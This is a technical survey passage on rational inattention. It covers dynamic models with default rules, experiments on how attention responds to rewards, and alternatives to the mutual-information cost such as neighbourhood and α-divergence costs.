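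As in the static problem, the decision maker needs only one signal for each action. The merging argument alone no longer proves this, because information that is useless today may be useful later. But the cost is proportional to mutual information and she discounts the future, so she never loses by waiting to acquire information until she needs it.

The remaining difficulty is that today's learning changes tomorrow's beliefs. The static solution requires the value of a belief to be linear in its probabilities, and here it is not. Steiner and colleagues avoid this problem by using the identity that led to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to replace mutual information with the average divergence from a default rule g(y|h), which may depend on past actions but not on the state.

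If the default rule is fixed, she behaves as if she could see the state but had to pay for departing from the default. Her beliefs no longer matter, so the problem can be solved backwards from the future:

q(y|x,h) = g(y|h) exp( (U(x,y) + βE[V(x′,h′)])/λ ) / Z(x,h), with V(x,h) = λ ln Z(x,h).

Here x′ is the next state and h′ is the list of past actions with y added. The exponential formula now contains the current payoff plus the expected future value. The last step is to choose the best default rule, which equals her average behaviour after each history. The problem after each history is then a static one of the kind solved earlier.

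Without the term g(y|h), this is the dynamic logit that John Rust used in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines. As in the static case, the term acts like a penalty of −λ ln g(y|h) for taking an unusual action. Both models can therefore fit the same data but make different predictions when prices change. If engines become more expensive, the company replaces them less often and has less reason to check whether they need replacing. Steiner and colleagues conclude that the standard model underestimates how much demand would fall. For the same reason, studies of migration may overestimate the cost of moving and underestimate the effect of a subsidy.

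### Why people repeat their choices

In the simplest example from Steiner and colleagues, a person guesses which of two equally likely states holds in each of two periods. A correct guess is worth 1, information costs 1 per nat, and she receives no feedback. If the state changes between periods with probability 0.1, guessing right rather than wrong in the first period is worth 1 in that period and 0.8 in the next. The log odds that her first guess is right are therefore 1.8, a probability of 86 per cent.

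By the second period, her old guess has a 79 per cent chance of being right. She would acquire more information only if she were less than 73 per cent sure, so she repeats her guess without checking. An observer might conclude that she dislikes change, although she has no such preference. If the probability that the state changes were above about 16 per cent, she would check. If the two states were independent, she would change her guess half the time.

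The same happens when the choices continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, her accuracy settles at 88 per cent. She repeats her last action 99 per cent of the time when it is still right and 54 per cent of the time when it is now wrong, so she takes about two periods on average to react to a lasting change. Her choice depends only on the current state and her last action, because she holds the same posterior whenever she takes a given action. A person who receives noisy signals that she did not choose would need to keep track of all of them.

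Free information can make such a person less accurate. Suppose the state changes with probability 0.3 and she learns the true state after each decision. Her accuracy falls from 76 to 73 per cent, because what she learns for today's decision no longer helps tomorrow. She is still better off, since her information cost is lower. Accuracy falls only if the feedback leaves her less certain than her own learning would. When the state changes with probability 0.1, she can guess the state she has just seen and be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent without feedback.

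### Why people delay

A person who faces a cost per nat of information has no reason to postpone a decision, because she could acquire the same information immediately. A limit on how much information she can process per period does give her a reason to wait. Steiner and colleagues consider a person with such a limit who must identify which of two equally likely states holds. The state does not change, and each period of waiting lowers her payoff.

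Suppose she can process 0.1 nats per period, waiting costs 0.05 per period, and she has at most six periods. Each nat of information then costs 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. At that cost, the guessing formula gives an accuracy of 88 per cent. This takes 0.33 nats, so she decides after 3.3 periods on average. Her accuracy is the same whether she decides early or late. Before the last period, the chance that she stops waiting is also constant, at about 25 per cent per period.

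People with intermediate capacity take the longest to decide. Those with very little capacity decide quickly because waiting would teach them almost nothing, and those with a lot decide quickly because they soon know enough. The relationship between speed and accuracy in an experiment may therefore depend on whether the researcher compares different people or the same person's decisions.

The default-rule method has also made larger models easier to solve. In *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics*, Costain, Nakov and Rodari (2021) adapt it to shops that set both regular and sale prices. They approximate the attention problem with one in which precise decisions are costly, and calibrate the resulting model to data from retail stores.

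## Experiments on the mutual-information cost and its rivals, 2013–2026

All the solutions so far assume that information costs λ per nat or that a person can process only a fixed number of bits. Economists can rarely test either assumption with field data, because they seldom know both the state and the payoffs that shoppers or firms face, but in a laboratory they can set both.

In the standard experiment, a subject looks at 100 red and blue balls on a screen and bets on which of two possible numbers of balls are red. There is no time limit, so anyone willing to count can be right every time, and a few people do. The subject faces the same problem dozens of times with the balls rearranged, which lets the experimenter estimate q(y|x) directly.

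If the two states are equally likely and a correct bet pays w, the exponential formula gives an accuracy a that satisfies

ln( a/(1 − a) ) = w/λ.

Each reward therefore provides its own estimate of λ, and the estimates should agree.

Caplin and Dean ran this test in their 2013 paper. One group of 41 subjects had to tell 47 red balls from 53, and another group of 46 had the harder task of telling 49 from 51. The prize for a correct answer was $2, $10, $20 or $30, and each subject saw 50 screens at each prize. Accuracy rose with the prize, but more slowly than it would with a constant λ, so the estimate of λ rose too.

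Subjects who care less about each extra dollar as the prize grows would produce the same pattern. Caplin and Dean therefore measured each subject's risk aversion with a separate set of lotteries. Among 50 subjects with usable answers, 17 had a significantly higher λ at $30 than at $2 if utility was linear in money. Allowing for risk aversion reduced the number to 13, while two had a significantly lower λ. Later experiments mostly avoid the problem by paying in probability points, each adding one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Expected utility is linear in these points.

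### Attention responds to rewards

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran four experiments with the same kind of display. The first tested whether people adjust their attention at all. Its 28 subjects had to tell whether the display had 49 or 51 red balls, the two possible states. Option A paid 50 points in both states. Option B paid 30 or 40 points in state 1 and 52 or 55 in state 2, so learning the state was hardly worthwhile. Dean and Neligh then added option C, which paid 100 points in state 1 and nothing in state 2.

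Adding C raised B's share of choices in state 2 from 28 to 56 per cent. In state 1, where B is a mistake, its share barely changed. The increase in state 2 is the violation of regularity that Matějka and McKay had described in theory. Neither random tastes nor a signal of fixed quality can produce it.

In the second experiment, 52 subjects guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the lowest reward to 75 per cent at the highest. Some information cost can explain a subject's behaviour in this task if she chooses the more likely number given what she knows, and if her accuracy never falls as the reward rises. Of the subjects, 81 per cent showed no significant violation of either condition.

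These results also count against a fixed capacity. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for any theory in which the set of available channels never changes. When a correct answer paid 5 points, subjects earned 3.34 on average. They would have earned 3.56 with the accuracy they reached when it paid 40. If the channel they used at the higher reward had also been available at the lower one for no extra cost, they should have used it there too.

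Caplin and colleagues rejected fixed capacity for this task and for two others, in which subjects judged which of two shapes was more common or counted dots. They could not reject it for two further tasks. In one, subjects judged how many of seven equations were correct, and accuracy was already 83 per cent at the lowest reward, which left little room to improve. In the other, subjects judged an angle by eye. Extra effort may not help there, since they could not check the answer by counting.

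### The response is too small

The table uses the average accuracies from the 49-or-51 task. The third column gives the λ that each accuracy implies, and the last column shows what accuracy would have been if λ had stayed at its value for the lowest reward.

| Reward, points | Accuracy | Implied λ, points per nat | Accuracy with constant λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 44 | 99.6% |
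| 70 | 72% | 74 | over 99.9% |
| 95 | 75% | 85 | over 99.9% |

If capacity were fixed, accuracy would have stayed at 67 per cent. The observed response lies between the predictions of fixed capacity and of a constant cost per unit of information, and is much closer to the fixed-capacity prediction.

Averaging across people exaggerates the failure, however. Suppose two people both follow the formula exactly, one with λ = 1 and the other with λ = 1,000. When the reward rises from 5 to 95, the first stays almost perfect and the second stays close to guessing, so their average accuracy rises only from 75 to 76 per cent. An economist who fitted one λ to the average would wrongly reject the formula.

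Dean and Neligh therefore repeated the test within subjects. They made 221 comparisons between pairs of rewards faced by the same person. Accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 of them and significantly too fast in 8. Some displays may be harder than others, which would flatten an individual's response in the same way, but Dean and Neligh expected this variation to be small because each display had 100 balls in random positions. Subjects were more accurate in the first quarter of the session than later, but dropping that quarter did not change the result.

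One way to fix the formula is to let the marginal cost of information rise with the amount acquired. Dean and Neligh fitted a cost proportional to mutual information raised to a power, and the best-fitting power was 4.23. The optimal channel still has the exponential form, but λ is now the marginal cost at the chosen amount of information. With this power, doubling the information multiplies the marginal cost by about nine.

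They fit the data equally well by keeping the price constant and replacing entropy with another function of beliefs, as Caplin and Dean had done in 2013. In the earlier data, the root-mean-square error in predicting subjects' posteriors was about 14 percentage points with the mutual-information formula and about 4 with the new function.

### Changing the prior

When the prior changes, a cost equal to the expected change in a fixed function of beliefs leaves the optimal posteriors unchanged, as mutual information does, but a power of mutual information generally changes them.

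In Dean and Neligh's third experiment, 54 subjects judged, for $10, whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. The prior probability of 47 red balls was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. If posteriors are fixed, behaviour at even odds determines behaviour at the other priors. For example, someone who is only 70 per cent sure of her answers at even odds should always bet on the likelier state without looking when the prior is 0.75 or higher.

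Most subjects who should have stopped looking did not, but the difference between groups was in the predicted direction. At a prior of 0.75, 27 per cent of those who should have stopped always made the same bet, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Dean and Neligh also compared the posteriors of subjects who should have kept looking with their earlier posteriors. Only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference, at the 10 per cent level. Variation in difficulty would make the prediction look worse than it is. However, the power cost, which does not keep posteriors fixed, best described 43 per cent of these subjects, a larger share than any other cost did.

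The subjects took the prior into account. Their average behaviour was clearly consistent with betting on the likelier state given what they had learned, except at a prior of 0.85, where the result was borderline.

### Differences between people

Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, varied the reward much more finely to estimate each person's curve of accuracy against reward. Each of 81 subjects counted dots on 100 screens, for rewards between 1 and 100 probability points. Each screen had between 38 and 42 dots, so a random guess was right 20 per cent of the time.

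Different costs produce curves of different shapes:

- mutual information gives a logistic curve;
- a fixed fee for becoming informed gives two flat levels with a jump between them;
- a cost of making a normally distributed signal more precise gives a curve that rises ever more slowly;
- Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's with one extra parameter, can give several shapes, including an S.

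The behaviour of over 85 per cent of subjects was consistent with some information cost, but only slightly more than half responded to the reward. Among those who responded, mutual information or Tsallis entropy gave the best fit for about two-thirds, the fixed fee for a quarter and the normal signal for a seventh. A person with a fixed fee may ignore a small change in incentives but react sharply to a slightly larger one, which matters for policy.

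Economists can also recover attention costs without assuming a formula for them. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, treat accuracy as the output of a competitive firm and the reward as its price. A competitive firm produces until its marginal cost equals the price, so economists can infer its costs from its supply curve.

This method can be applied to the averages in the table above. Subjects chose 71 per cent accuracy over 67 per cent when the reward was 40 points but not when it was 5, so the extra 4.35 percentage points must have cost between 0.2 and 1.7 points. Adding the corresponding limits for the other steps gives a total cost of between 2.8 and 5.4 points for the average subject to go from 67 to 75 per cent accuracy. The calculation does not assume that the cost is based on mutual information or takes any other particular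 form.

Rational inattention assumes that people know what attention costs them. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking subjects how much they would pay to make a task easier. An easier task is worth more when the reward for accuracy is higher. Subjects did offer more as the reward rose, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their own attention costs correctly. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the error.

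### States that look alike

A different failure appears with more than two states. In Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment, 23 subjects judged whether the number of red balls was in the upper or lower half of a range centred near 50. The range contained between 8 and 20 equally likely numbers, and a correct answer paid $10.

The exponential formula depends on the state only through the payoffs, which are the same at 51 red balls as at 60, so accuracy should also be the same. Instead, subjects' accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each additional ball away from an even split.

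Mutual information cannot capture this because it ignores how alike two states look, so renaming or reordering the states leaves it unchanged. It also allows behaviour to change abruptly between neighbouring states. With an accuracy of 80 per cent, for example, the probability of answering "upper half" would rise from 20 to 80 per cent when one ball changed colour at the threshold.

Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, let the cost depend on which states are close together. They group the states into overlapping neighbourhoods Xᵢ, each with its own unit cost κᵢ. The total cost is

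Σ κᵢ P(Xᵢ) I(x;y | Xᵢ),

where P(Xᵢ) is the prior probability of the neighbourhood and the last factor is the mutual information between state and action for someone who already knows that the state lies in Xᵢ. Two states are expensive to tell apart if they share many neighbourhoods. The formula is not only a convenient way to describe distance, since Hébert and Woodford derive it from a process in which a person gathers evidence step by step. In an earlier paper, Hébert and Woodford, in *Information Costs and Sequential Information Sampling*, argue that taking account of how close states are, which they call perceptual distance, lets such costs predict behaviour in perceptual experiments accurately, unlike mutual information.

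The optimal channel follows from the same calculation as before. Let gᵢ(y) be the average probability of action y within neighbourhood i. As with g, small changes in gᵢ have no first-order effect on the cost, so the condition in each state is

U(x,y) − Σ κᵢ ln( q(y|x)/gᵢ(y) ) = μ(x),

where the sum covers only the neighbourhoods that contain x. If K(x) is the sum of their unit costs, q(y|x) is proportional to exp(U(x,y)/K(x)) multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the gᵢ(y). The overall probability g(y) has given way to probabilities in nearby states, so behaviour in one state pulls behaviour in its neighbours towards it.

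For example, suppose four equally likely states lie in a row, and the payoff is 1 for saying correctly whether the state is in the upper or lower pair. One neighbourhood contains all four states, and three smaller ones each contain two adjacent states. If κᵢ is 0.5 for every neighbourhood, accuracy is 84 per cent in the two outer states and 76 per cent in the two inner ones. With a mutual-information cost of 0.721 per nat, accuracy would be 80 per cent in all four.

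Dean and Neligh fitted this kind of cost to their fourth experiment. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, was 326, compared with 485 for mutual information. When they fitted the second and fourth experiments together, neighbourhoods alone left the score at about 1,690. With only two states, all the neighbourhoods that matter reduce to one, so the cost is mutual information again and predicted accuracy still responds too strongly to the reward. Combining neighbourhoods with a more flexible function than entropy reduced the score to 647. A cost that corrects one of the two failures therefore need not correct the other.

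### Costs that depend on beliefs

Neighbourhood costs are posterior-separable, which means they equal the expected change in a convex function T of beliefs. Caplin, Dean and Leahy developed this class of costs in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2022. The concave envelope still identifies the best posteriors.

At those posteriors, the marginal cost of beliefs equals the marginal payoff, so finding them means inverting the derivative of T. Bloedel and colleagues carry out the inversion with the convex conjugate

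T*(v) = max over beliefs b of [ Σ v(x)b(x) − T(b) ].

The gradient of T* is the belief that attains this maximum. If b(·|y) is the optimal posterior after action y, then

b(·|y) = ∇T*( (U(·,y) − μ)/λ ) and q(y|x) = g(y) b(x|y)/p(x).

When T is negative entropy, the gradient is an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials, which gives the logit formula again. With other functions, the posterior probability of one state can depend on the payoffs in every state. The general formula is useful only if T* is simple, and Bloedel and colleagues know of no simple T* for Hébert and Woodford's costs. They propose a related function, nested Shannon entropy, for which both T and T* are simple. It represents a person who first learns which group of similar states she is in, then about the states within it.

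Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *The Cost of Information*, start from a different principle, that running an independent test twice should cost twice as much as running it once. Mutual information violates it. An 80 per cent accurate signal about two equally likely states carries 0.278 bits, but a second, independent signal of the same quality adds only 0.183 bits because the first has already removed some of the uncertainty. With constant marginal costs, the price of an experiment is instead

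Σ β(x,z) D( q(·|x)‖q(·|z) ),

summed over all pairs of different states. The weight β(x,z) says how hard it is to tell x from z, and making it larger for states that are close together accounts for perceptual distance. The condition for the optimal channel is that

p(x)U(x,y) − Σ β(x,z) ln( q(y|x)/q(y|z) ) + Σ β(z,x) q(y|z)/q(y|x)

has the same value for every action in use in state x, where both sums run over the other states z. The action marginal no longer appears. Each state is linked directly to every other state, and there is no general closed form for q. If the weights do not depend on the prior, the optimal posteriors usually move when the prior changes.

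Constant marginal costs do little to explain why accuracy responds so weakly to rewards. In the two-state task, one person's accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent when the reward rose nineteenfold. With constant marginal costs, a 70 per cent rise in the reward would have been enough, and with mutual-information costs, a 59 per cent rise.

### Replacing the logarithm

Bloedel and colleagues also generalise the identity behind the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, in which mutual information is the smallest average divergence from a common reference distribution. Writing m(y) for that distribution, their f-information is the minimum over m of

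Σ m(y) f( q(y|x₁)/m(y), …, q(y|xₙ)/m(y) ),

where f is a convex function that is zero when all its arguments are 1. The class includes every posterior-separable cost. Its optimality condition again uses a conjugate, f*:

q(y|x) = m(y) ∂f*/∂v(x), evaluated at v = pU(·,y) − μ,

where pU(·,y) multiplies each payoff by the prior probability of its state, and the multipliers μ make the probabilities add to 1. Every action in use must also give f* its highest value on the menu, which takes the place of the support condition.

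The condition is easiest to use when f is a separate sum over states, f = Σ p(x)φ(q(y|x)/m(y)). Then

q(y|x) = m(y) ψ′( U(x,y) − μ(x) ),

where ψ is the conjugate of φ and μ(x) now stands for the multiplier divided by p(x). As in the logit formula, each state can be solved separately once m is known, but any of a wide range of increasing functions can replace the exponential. The reference distribution m is generally no longer the overall probability of each action. Bloedel and colleagues interpret m(y) as the salience of action y.

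For example, if φ(t) = ½(t − 1)², then ψ′(s) is 1 + s, or zero if that is negative. In the guessing problem with two equally likely states and a reward of w, accuracy is then ½ + w/4, which rises linearly to 100 per cent at w = 2, whereas under mutual information it never reaches 100 per cent. Accuracy therefore responds even more strongly to rewards with this φ than with mutual information, so this choice does not help explain the experimental results.

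Bloedel and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions φ and at least three states, mutual information is the only cost of this separable kind whose predictions a posterior-separable cost can always match. They show the difference by counting the actions a person needs, which never exceed the number of states with posterior-separable costs but sometimes exceed it by one with the other separable costs.

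### A family with one extra parameter

Takashi Ui's *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* chooses functions φ that are powers, so that a single number α describes the shape of the cost. From here on, α refers to this number. The divergence between the action distribution in a state and the reference distribution is

4/(1 − α²) · [ 1 − Σ q(y|x)^((1−α)/2) m(y)^((1+α)/2) ],

with limits at α = −1 and α = 1. At α = −1 it is the relative entropy that leads to mutual information. The cost is λ times the average divergence, minimised over m.

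Ui finds the best m explicitly. It is proportional to a power mean of the action's probabilities across states: the arithmetic mean at α = −1, the geometric mean at α = 1 and the harmonic mean at α = 3. With r = (3 + α)/2, the optimal channel is

q(y|x) = m(y) [ 1 + (1 − r)(U(x,y) − μ(x))/λ ]^(1/(1−r))

for all the actions that m includes, with zero in place of the bracket if it is negative. The bracket raised to its power is a q-exponential, a function from statistical physics that becomes the ordinary exponential as r approaches 1. (The q in its name is the parameter written here as r, and has nothing to do with the channel.) When α is 1 or more, a person may also choose actions outside m, but only the best of them in each state.

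The parameter α changes which actions she takes as well as how often. Suppose there are three equally likely states and λ = 1. Action A yields 2, 1 and −7 in the three states, B yields 1, 2 and −8, and C always yields 0. The entries are her probabilities of choosing A, B and C, in per cent.

| α | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 64, 24, 12 | 24, 64, 12 | 0.1, 0.0, 99.9 |
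| 0 | 64, 19, 17 | 21, 61, 18 | 2, 1, 97 |
| 3 | 50, 0, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 100 |

For −1 ≤ α < 1, she uses every action in the consideration set in every state; the 0.0 in the table is a very small probability, rounded down. For α < −1, she drops an action in any state where its payoff is below a cut-off. For α ≥ 1, she can use a few actions in every state and add only the best of the others in each state. At α = 3, for example, she uses C in every state. She never chooses B in state 1, although it pays more than C there, because A pays even more.

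In the two-state guessing problem, accuracy a satisfies

(2a)^(1−r) − (2(1 − a))^(1−r) = (1 − r)w/λ.

The next table starts from a person who is right 80 per cent of the time and shows how she responds to higher rewards.

| α | Accuracy if the reward doubles | Increase in reward needed for 95% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 100% | 1.5 times |
| −1 (mutual information) | 94% | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 88% | 5.1 times |
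| 3 | 86% | 17 times |
| 24 | 81% | about 34 million times |

With the mutual-information cost, the error rate falls exponentially as the reward w grows. For α > −1, the error rate eventually falls only as w^(−2/(1+α)), so at α = 3 the reward must quadruple to halve an already small error rate.

### What the estimate near 3 assumes

Ui estimated α from 52 subjects who each guessed 200 times whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. He let λ differ between subjects but assumed the same α for everyone. The best estimate was 3.18, and the likelihood implies a 95 per cent interval of about 2.2 to 4.7 if the answers are independent. Mutual information, which corresponds to α = −1, fits far worse.

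When he assumed that all subjects also had the same λ, the estimate rose to about 24. Dean and Neligh's estimate, which also assumed identical subjects, is equivalent to 23.8. The last row of the table above shows why such estimates describe a single person poorly. When subjects are assumed to be identical, those who were almost always right and those who were guessing both count as evidence that accuracy barely responds to rewards. At α = 3, one person needs only 2.1 times the reward to go from 67 to 75 per cent accuracy, so the weak response of average accuracy to rewards must come mostly from differences between people.

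The estimate of 3.18 removes those differences between subjects only as far as λ captures them. It assumes that every display was equally hard and that each subject's λ was constant for the whole session, although subjects were more accurate at the start. Variation within a subject flattens that subject's curve, just as variation between subjects flattens the average curve, so it would make the estimate of α too high. The nine subjects fitted as pure guessers and the three fitted as always right do not affect the estimate, so it depends entirely on the other 40.

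The data also cannot show that α-divergence is the right kind of cost. In a symmetric problem with two equally likely states, the probability of a correct answer equals the posterior probability of the state chosen, so a posterior-separable cost based on powers of beliefs has the same form as Ui's. Distinguishing the two costs would require more states or unequal priors. No value of α accounts for perceptual distance either, because the formula treats states with identical payoffs alike.

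### The case for keeping mutual information

The mutual-information cost has one free parameter, which an economist can estimate in one problem and use in any other. The extra parameters in its rivals have not carried over well so far. Caplin and Dean introduced a cost function with an exponent that equals 1 for mutual information. The best-fitting exponent was 7.0 in their 2013 data and 13.4 in Dean and Neligh's second experiment. It was 1.05 in the fourth experiment, but the reward never changed there, so the data contained little information about the exponent. Part of the instability probably comes from pooling different people, which Ui's method reduces.

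The optimal channel is also much easier to find with mutual information, because g is the only unknown. This makes it practical to use estimators such as Zhu's, which solve the attention problem many thousands of times. Ui's family retains much of this simplicity, while neighbourhood costs and constant marginal costs retain less.

The shape of the cost matters less when people acquire little information. For a small reward w, accuracy in the two-state problem is close to ½ + w/(4λ) for every α. If λ is two and a half times the reward, accuracy is 60 per cent with mutual information and 59 per cent at α = 3. Some predictions also hold for many costs. Dean and Neligh cite a market experiment by Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart, which confirmed that people with higher information costs respond more strongly to a payment for taking part in an uncertain transaction and base their decisions on worse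 information. This result supports rational inattention but does not favour mutual information over its rivals.

The coding justification for the mutual-information cost is harder to test in these experiments because it applies to someone who can encode many decisions together, while subjects have to answer each screen before they see the next. A firm that reviews thousands of prices at once is closer to that case, and we can learn little from the ball-counting results about how well the formula would describe such a firm.
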